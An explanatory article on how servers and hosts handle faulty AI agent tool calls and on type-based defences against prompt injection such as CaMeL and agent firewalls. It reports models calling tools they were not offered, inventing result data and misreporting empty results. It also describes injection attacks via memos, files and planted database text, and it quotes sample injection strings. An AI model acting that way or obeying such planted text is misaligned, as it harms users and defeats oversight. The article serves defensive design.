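| Repair and report | Pays 1.20 euros | A receipt with a note that it read "1.200" as 1.20 |
| Repair silently | Pays 1.20 euros | An ordinary receipt for 1.20 euros |

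If a tool rejects a call without explaining why, the model has to guess what was wrong. It might repeat the call, send 1.2 instead, or report that the account is empty. If the tool explains the fault, the model can look for the right value in the conversation. For example, if a lease gives the rent as 1,200 euros, the model can send the number 1200. If the conversation doesn't contain the answer, the model can ask the user.

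Both kinds of repair make the payment before the user can correct the server's guess. If the server pays 1.20 euros when the user meant 1,200, a second payment can make up the difference. But if it pays 1,200 euros when the user meant 1.20, somebody has to recover 1,198.80 euros from the recipient. A note on the receipt helps the user notice the mistake sooner, but only after the money has moved.

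A developer can adopt silent repair without meaning to, because Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, converts types and ignores extra fields by default. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) used these defaults. They would turn `"1.200"` into 1.2, which satisfies the bank's rule that amounts must be above zero.

The text `"10"` is different because it means ten under both conventions. Converting it loses no information about the payment, but it hides a fault that may spread if nobody notices it.

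One system can combine several responses. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models cooperate on a bomb-disposal game, the software fixes minor formatting faults without comment. If the format is worse but the software can still extract an action, it carries out the action and warns the model on the next turn. Otherwise it returns an error. If the software guesses the action wrong, the models lose a round of a game.

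### Two error channels in MCP

An explanation helps only if it reaches the model. MCP can return an error in two ways. A protocol error replaces the result with a code and a message, which the client program handles. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with the flag `isError: true`, and its text normally goes into the model's context.

The June 2025 specification put "invalid arguments" in the first category and "invalid input data" in the second, so developers treated the same fault differently. That August, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (SEP-1303; fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed moving all validation failures to the second category so that models would receive the errors and could correct their calls.

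The proposal's example is a tool that books flights. Its schema can check that a date has the form dd/mm/yyyy, but not that it is in the future. When the server returned only the protocol error "Invalid params", the model had no information about what was wrong. According to the proposal, the coding assistant Cursor typically chose dates in 2024 and sent the same request three times. An error that includes the rule and today's date lets the model pick the right year. The proposal predicts higher completion rates but doesn't measure them.

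MCP adopted the change. Under the current Model Context Protocol specification, clients SHOULD show tool execution errors to the model and MAY show it protocol errors, which now cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server faults. The official Python SDK makes the same distinction. According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, the SDK checks arguments against the schema before it runs the developer's function, and returns any failure as an error the model can read.

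In practice, servers report failures less consistently. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) sent harmless faulty calls to ten live servers and recorded 21 failures. Eight came back as protocol errors, including three of the ten calls with faulty arguments. Ten were tool execution errors, and three looked like successes apart from their text. Six of the servers used protocol versions older than SEP-1303, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

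### What a useful error contains

Mehan also examined what a program could learn from each failure without interpreting prose. The typed fields identified 18 of the 21 as failures but never gave a specific cause. The text gave a cause in 19 cases and the faulty item in 18. No reply indicated whether it was safe to repeat the call.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, recommends putting such information in fields. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026, not a standard. It expires on 1 January 2027, and IETF rules allow citing it only as work in progress. The proposed structured error format includes a stable code, a true-or-false field for whether a retry makes sense, an optional waiting time, and a list of every faulty field. With the full list, the model doesn't have to discover the faults one turn at a time. For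 a validation error, the retry field is false, meaning the client must change the request before sending it again.

MCP has no standard fields for this, so the bank would put most of it in the text:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "No payment was made. 'amount' must be a JSON number in euros. Received the text \"1.200\". Send 1200 for twelve hundred euros or 1.2 for one euro twenty. If the conversation does not settle which, ask the user."
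  }]
}
```

The two suggested values probably matter most. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two models plan moves in 50 small text-adventure games, with at most four attempts per game. After an invalid plan, the model received one of several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after an invalid plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
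| Short rejection message | 14 of 50 games won | 8 of 50 |
| Location of the fault and the rejected move | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid moves, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus valid moves, in JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

Feedback that only pointed out the fault helped little. Adding valid alternatives helped more, and prose worked about as well as JSON. But a list of valid moves also gives the model information about the state of the game, which may account for part of the gain. For a payment, listing the saved recipients could lead the model to pay one of them instead of a new landlord, just as enforcing that list during generation could.

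### How often models recover

Verma's study has the most useful figures on retries, although its models wrote structured answers instead of calling tools. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema in the prompt. When an answer failed validation, the model received the error and could try again up to three times.

About 76% of first attempts were valid. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 of its first attempts because it wrapped its JSON in a code fence. The other eight models produced 229 faulty first attempts. Verma's counts imply that 228 of these ended in a valid answer, after 247 retries in total, so a fault usually took one extra turn to fix.

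Haiku eventually corrected 451 of its 475 failures but needed about 1.8 retries per failure, partly because of the error messages it received. The fence caused a JSON syntax error, which prevented the validator from reporting that a field was also too long. In all 24 cases where Haiku ran out of attempts, the same field had exceeded its limit from the start. Verma counted valid answers without checking whether they were right.

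Smaller open models recover less reliably, and where the error appears makes a large difference. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave six models error messages that included the value to change. When the error was in the tool result, where MCP puts it, five of the six corrected the call in 2% to 80% of cases. They almost always acted correctly when the software removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message.

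Hosts should be careful about copying this. A malicious server can write instructions into an error message, and a model may give them more weight if they appear to come from the user. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not test it.

Other evidence is thin. In Caldeira's bank-transfer demonstration, the agent did not attempt a repair after an opaque rejection, but made a correct call on its second attempt after an error about the missing approval code. This was a single illustrative run. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested detailed validation errors on a model with half a billion parameters. Schemas reduced malformed calls, but the model completed no tasks under any condition. *When to Intervene?* (2026), which covers agent errors of every kind, found that agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web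 tasks. None of these studies compares all four responses on the same faulty calls.

### What automatic repair achieves

Verma also tested the simplest repair by removing the code fence from 681 failed outputs and validating them again. This repair needs no further model call, but only 48.0% of the outputs passed, and most of the others had a field that was too long. Verma suggests removing the fence first and then sending the model any remaining error, but has not tested how well this works.

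Repair rules can do more when developers fit them to particular tools. In *Beyond Prompts*, a study from Airbnb, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used a search program to improve the software around GPT-5.4 mini. On a function-calling benchmark where the unmodified agent scored 51.0%, changing only the prompt added 5.8 points on average. The gain was 14.2 points when the program could also write rules that silently corrected arguments, returned errors, or blocked calls whose preconditions were not met. The study doesn't separate the effects of these three kinds of rule, so silent correction may account for only part of the gain. Without the restriction to these three kinds, the gain fell to 6.5 points. Zhao and colleagues warn that unrestricted edits can change what a call means.

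When a live service doesn't check the values in a request, it can return wrong results without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. One service for finding people expected company sizes in the form "51,200". When the request contained "51-200", the service dropped the filter and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no filter. All 111 violations of rules that the schema stated in a form software could check produced an error, but 44 of the 61 violations of rules stated only in the description failed silently.

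Twelve models then used such services for ordinary tasks. They detected the silent failures in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases they wrongly told the user that no matching records existed. A model might find it easier to question an ordinary receipt for 1.20 euros, because the receipt contains the amount, but these results give little reason to rely on the model to notice the error.

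### Tools the host did not offer

Some faulty calls should be refused even if they would run without error. *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026), a report from the research lab Answer.AI, describes a conversation in which Claude 4.5 called a function that Czapla had not made available to it. The function existed in the same programming environment, and the software ran it without checking whether the model had permission.

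Czapla reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6 by switching off a library's check on tool names. The model had one tool, for reading web pages. When told in a message that it could also use `read_secret`, it called that function on request. Adding an exclamation mark to the message made it decline, so a few tests could miss the fault. In an MCP example, Claude Sonnet had access only to a tool for listing GitHub issues but called another one and obtained Czapla's email address. Gemini and Grok models made similar calls in more contrived tests.

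Suppose the bank's user wants only a summary of the month, so the host offers `list_payments` and withholds `send_payment`. If a malicious memo causes the model to call `send_payment` anyway, the server receives a valid call to a real tool. Only the host has the list of tools it offered, so it has to check the name against that list and refuse the call. It should also refuse names that almost match, because correcting a tool's name means guessing which action the call was meant to request.

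The host can still explain the refusal. In one of Czapla's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an error about the undefined tool, apologised and listed the tool it did have. Constrained decoding also keeps forbidden names out, but the model may then misuse a permitted tool. When Czapla asked GPT-5.2 to add a message and offered only the web reader, it repeatedly fetched example.com until it ran out of calls. Anthropic's strict mode was also less practical than comparing a name with a list, which takes one line of code. Strict mode accepted at most 20 tools at the time, and with 15 it took a minute to prepare the grammar and doubled the response time.

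### When repair is defensible

Repair is defensible if the input has only one possible meaning, the action is reversible, and the change leaves a visible record.

The first condition excludes some repairs that look harmless. Suppose a model's output stops at `{"amount": 10` because it reached its length limit. Adding the closing brace produces valid JSON, but the model may have been about to write 1000. Removing a code fence is safer because it leaves every value unchanged.

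A request for the last `"10"` payments also meets the second condition, since listing payments changes nothing, but a request to send `"10"` euros does not, because the bank may be unable to recover the money. For the transfer, the server could convert `"10"` and prepare a draft payment for the user to confirm, which fits Gaikwad's preference for actions that clients can preview, cancel or undo. Without that confirmation, rejecting the call is better, even for `"10"`, because an extra turn does little harm compared with a wrong payment.

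A visible record means the user sees the converted value before confirming, the result includes the change, and the developer can count repairs in a log. The server should also validate the repaired call from the beginning, as the software in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) does.

A note to the model is a weak safeguard by itself. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that were warned about suspect figures from a data service still reported them in 64.4% of runs. A prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. Those warnings concerned faulty results, but a model could just as easily ignore a note about a converted amount.

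### Wasted turns and retry loops

Critics of strict rejection say it wastes turns and can trap an agent in retries. Verma's figures suggest that recent commercial models usually lose few turns, but agents do get stuck. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found that keeping a failed call in the context raised the probability that the model would repeat it from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy.

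Larger models can get stuck too. Woo and colleagues had a coding agent fetch data from a service that refused access. The two Qwen3 models they tested made an average of 7.7 and 3.8 requests, and wrote a results file with invented data in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively. When the researchers added a note that retrying could not help and that the model should tell the user, the agent made one request, reported the problem and wrote no file in all 12 runs. Each model had only six tasks, but the change suggests that a clear error can stop an agent from retrying as well as help it correct a call.

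A host can also limit the retry loop directly. Pan, at tianpan.co, recommends two or three retries before the agent fails cleanly or asks a person. Caldeira adds that the host should remember the arguments of failed calls and block identical ones. More retries don't help much without new information. On 15 of Ray and Goyal's games, neither model won more games with eight attempts than with four when the only feedback was a short rejection message. When the retries run out, the host should involve the user, because the server's guess is no more reliable after the model has failed to correct the amount.

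Retrying after a validation error is safe because the server rejected the call before acting on it. Retrying after a timeout is riskier because an action, such as a payment, may have gone through even though the reply never arrived. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that simply retried after unclear failures often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the outcome before retrying greatly reduced the duplicates.

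The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client repeats with each retry so that the server performs the action only once. The host should manage this key itself rather than leave it to the model. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the context also contained another key labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the other key was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. The bank's errors should also make clear whether any money has moved, which is why the example above begins with "No payment was made".

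## What strict types keep out and what they let through

A server can reject a faulty call only if it can detect the fault. A call to `send_payment` can go wrong in three ways: the message may be malformed, it may contain a value the bank doesn't permit, or the payment may not be what the user wanted. The bank's schema catches some of these faults much better than others.

| Property | What a check has to know | What the schema settles |
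|---|---|---|
| The message is well formed | The names and types of the fields | All of it |
| The values are permitted | The bank's rules and its records of accounts, balances and limits | An amount above zero, the three currencies and the length of the memo |
| The action is what the user wanted | What the user asked for | Nothing |

The schema accepts any text as a recipient, so "Anna" passes as easily as a real account number. A pattern could require the format of an IBAN but couldn't verify its two check digits, because JSON Schema can't do the arithmetic. The schema also can't check the balance, which is in the bank's ledger. The bank therefore has to do these checks in its own code.

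The schema can't settle whether the user wanted the payment, because the developer wrote it before the user asked for anything.

### A whole language inside one string

The Model Context Protocol specification has an example tool called `execute_sql`, which it uses to explain how clients copy arguments into headers. The tool takes two text fields, and these arguments satisfy its schema:

```json
{
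  "region": "us-west1",
  "query": "DELETE FROM accounts"
}
```

The `query` field accepts any SQL, including commands that erase data. A validator treats the query as text, but the database runs it as a program. A length limit wouldn't help much, since a command that erases data can fit in 20 characters.

File paths, web addresses and shell commands raise the same problem. Each is a separate language and needs its own recognizer, in addition to the check on the JSON around it. Removing the open field is often simpler. The bank could offer a `get_balance` tool that takes an account identifier and keep the query in the server's code, but an analyst could then ask only the questions the developer foresaw.

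The memo in `send_payment` is also free text. The bank never executes it, but the recipient's agent may read it, and 140 characters are enough for a stranger to ask that agent to settle an overpayment.

### How often unchecked values cause flaws

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for entries from January 2025 to February 2026. It found 119 records that mentioned MCP, but the abbreviation has other meanings, and only 24 passed the paper's checks. In 18 of the 24 (75%), software had used input without validating it properly. Sixteen were command injection, remote code execution or path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder.

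Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, had flaws of this kind. It passed text from tool calls to Git's command line, where Git treated a value beginning with `--output=` as an option instead of data. A path such as `../another-repo/.git` could also lead outside the repository the user had confined the server to. Anthropic fixed both flaws in December 2025.

The 75% is a share of published software bugs. It doesn't measure how many servers have such bugs, or how they compare with prompt injection, which He and colleagues treat as a separate kind of attack.

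Padilla instead tested live servers, running the full set of tests on 414 of the 640 MCP servers that scans confirmed on the public internet in July 2026. The tests flagged 38 servers for command injection, 29 for fetching web addresses chosen by an outsider, and 31 for letting calls bypass the schema. A server can appear in more than one count. The tests rely on signs such as slow or unusually long replies, and Padilla has not yet measured how often the tests are wrong.

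Padilla also confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them. The three described in detail all came from unvalidated input. One server pasted its search text into a database query, so the text `' OR 1=1 --` returned far more than an ordinary search. Another had a `fetch_url` tool that accepted any address, including an internal one where cloud servers get their credentials. Its maintainer narrowed that open string by adding a list of approved domains.

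Better input validation would not help some of these servers. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run shell commands for unauthenticated callers. Any command is valid input to such a tool, so the missing check is on who is calling.

### Types as a barrier between reading and acting

Narrow types can also protect a model from the text it reads. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions and never reads that text. The privileged model receives the quarantined model's answers as variables whose contents it can't see. It can pass a summary to the user, but it can't base a decision on the summary's contents.

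In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return some kinds of answer unsealed: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold a sentence, but a long list of numbers could spell one out, so Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists. A single enormous integer might do the same, which is a reason to give each number a range.

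The guarantee is that no attacker's words reach the model that acts. It depends on the developer, who has to vet every item on the lists and find types that still contain enough information for the task. Jacob and colleagues built three agents in this way:

- A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how favourable it is and one for how relevant.
- A scheduling agent receives a list of time slots instead of the other person's emails.
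- A bug-fixing agent receives file numbers, line numbers and categories instead of the bug report.

| Agent | Tasks completed without / with the barrier | Successful attacks without / with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

Each agent faced only one planted instruction, so the zeros alone are weak evidence. The design is a stronger reason to expect zeros, because rewording the instruction would not get it past the barrier.

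The shopping and scheduling agents lost nothing, since a score or a time slot contains what the privileged model needs. The bug fixer solved 81 of 180 problems instead of 123. A line number shows where to look, but the report may have explained what the program should have done.

The scheduling agent also has a gap that these tests didn't cover. It keeps the other person's description of the meeting in a sealed variable and copies it into the user's calendar. The privileged model reads the calendar when it plans the next meeting, so an instruction hidden in the description could reach that model then. To prevent this, the software has to track where the text came from.

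### A closed vocabulary for other people's agents

Sometimes the outside text comes from another agent that replies to the user's agent. A user's assistant might negotiate a trip with a travel company's agent, which could exaggerate, invent a deadline or ask for the user's medical history. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) put a translator between the two agents.

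A model first converts each incoming message into named fields, such as price per night or star rating. A program then removes every field and value that the vocabulary doesn't allow. Nobody can list all hotel names in advance, so the program replaces them with labels such as `hotel_3`. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant only as a label. An attacker may fool the model that converts the messages, but the program still checks its output.

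A model builds the vocabulary by reading ordinary conversations about travel, property or insurance and listing the fields they use, which gave 112 to 217 fields per subject. Abdelnabi and colleagues left attacks out of these conversations because a field for a full medical history might otherwise have entered the vocabulary. A second firewall makes the user's own data less precise before the assistant receives it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area".

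They tested the system on 864 attacks. With GPT-5 as the assistant, both firewalls together cut the success rate of manipulation attacks from 60.4% to 3.4% and of attempts to extract private data from 84.7% to 10.2%. In the travel tests, the closed vocabulary alone reduced successful manipulation from 55.3% to 1.1%.

The assistants still did most of their work with firewalls in place. During the privacy attacks on travel planning, GPT-5 covered 95.6% of the required steps, compared with 96.6% without firewalls. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 83.1% to 96.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, though that drop may be due to chance.

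The guarantee is that none of the other agent's free text reaches the assistant. It assumes that the user's own records contain no planted text and that a list of fields can cover the subject. The second assumption is realistic for hotel bookings. If two agents were writing software together, most fields would have to be free text, and replacing that text with labels would remove what they needed to discuss.

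### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps Willison's two models and runs a program between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python. For "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox", the plan might be:

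```python
bill = read_email(subject="Electricity bill")
amount = quarantined_model("Total due in euros?", bill, float)
account = quarantined_model("Account number to pay?", bill, str)
send_payment(amount=amount, currency="EUR", recipient=account)
```

An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, policies allow or refuse the call based on these labels.

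Untrusted text can't add a step to the plan. If the user asks only for a summary of the month, the plan contains no call to `send_payment`, so the stranger's memo can't trigger a payment. Paying the electricity bill is riskier because the bill's text supplies both the amount and the account number, so a forged bill could redirect the money. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a policy that prevents this by forbidding payments when the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source, but it also blocks payment of the genuine bill.

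CaMeL also assumes that the user's request and the tool definitions are trustworthy. The privileged model reads those definitions before it writes the plan, so tool poisoning could still corrupt the plan.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, measured how much CaMeL's policies restrict an agent, using the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted instructions. The banking part pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop it. A few attacks succeeded when CaMeL ran without policies. Adding policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but CaMeL then completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as before.

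One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Without policies, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. An attacker who wrote the file couldn't add a step to the plan but could trigger any tool already in it.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels can miss a dependency. Suppose a plan sets `rich` to true and changes it to false only if the user's balance is low. When the balance is high, that change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label `rich` as private, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low.

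Their own language, LLMbda, tracks such dependencies, with proofs in Lean. Untrusted input can't affect trusted outputs unless a plan explicitly marks an untrusted value as trusted, which is called endorsement. It can still affect whether the program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

CaMeLoT also checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states and searches for a path that would break a policy. If it finds one, it returns the path to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. This catches forbidden steps before any earlier payments go through. But the conversion simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

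### Passing text between agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three agents each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent fetched job applicants' details through a database agent, then put a summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. Those instructions included a command that an attacker had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated them as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

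The solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of sealed values, the same separation that prevents SQL injection. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without a defence were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

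On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the decreases were 13.4 and 0.85 points. These runs used no security policies, which would probably have blocked more tasks.

Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before it had the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches it wrote in advance. The model must also plan how to extract values from a tool's result before it has seen an example, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full output schemas to the tools. MCP makes output schemas optional, so a tool without one would need one added.

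### When the text has to decide

A barrier against untrusted text does little to impair a task if the agent's actions don't depend on the text's content. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested CaMeL-style isolation on an agent that summarised web pages. None of 210 attacks leaked the secret, and the agent still summarised nine of ten clean pages adequately. The agent's plan was the same whatever the page contained, which the paper calls the friendly case.

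The difficult tasks are those in which free text has to determine the action. A field that accepts only "dry" or "wet" allows two messages, and the currency field allows three. A 140-character memo allows about 10^277, even when limited to the ordinary characters on an English keyboard. A developer can vet every message the first two fields allow, but not every possible memo. A bug report needs some of the memo's freedom because nobody can list every bug in advance, but that freedom also lets the report contain an instruction.

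Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent exploited such a task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent had endorsed the file because it couldn't do the genuine task otherwise. Without endorsement, it blocked the attack. CaMeL's developers met the same case in their own tests and treated it as outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop.

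In that case a false account number was enough, so the attacker didn't need to insert an instruction. Closed vocabularies have the same weakness, since a travel agent can put an invented price into a valid price field. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may make the lie harder to notice. About three quarters of the manipulation that got past their firewalls consisted of valid offers, such as insurance add-ons, that didn't suit the user.

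Honest agents can return misleading values too. In the maintenance tests, some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so they returned data for similar ones. The types were correct, so the plan continued with the wrong figures.

A receiver can check whether a value is true only by comparing it with information from outside the message. The shopping agent takes the median score of all reviews, so one dishonest review has limited influence. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest comparing prices with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for 30 euros a night. For the electricity bill, the bank could compare the account number with the one the user paid last time and, if it has changed, ask the user to confirm it. That would catch the forged bill, and if the supplier had really changed banks, the user would have one question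 to answer.
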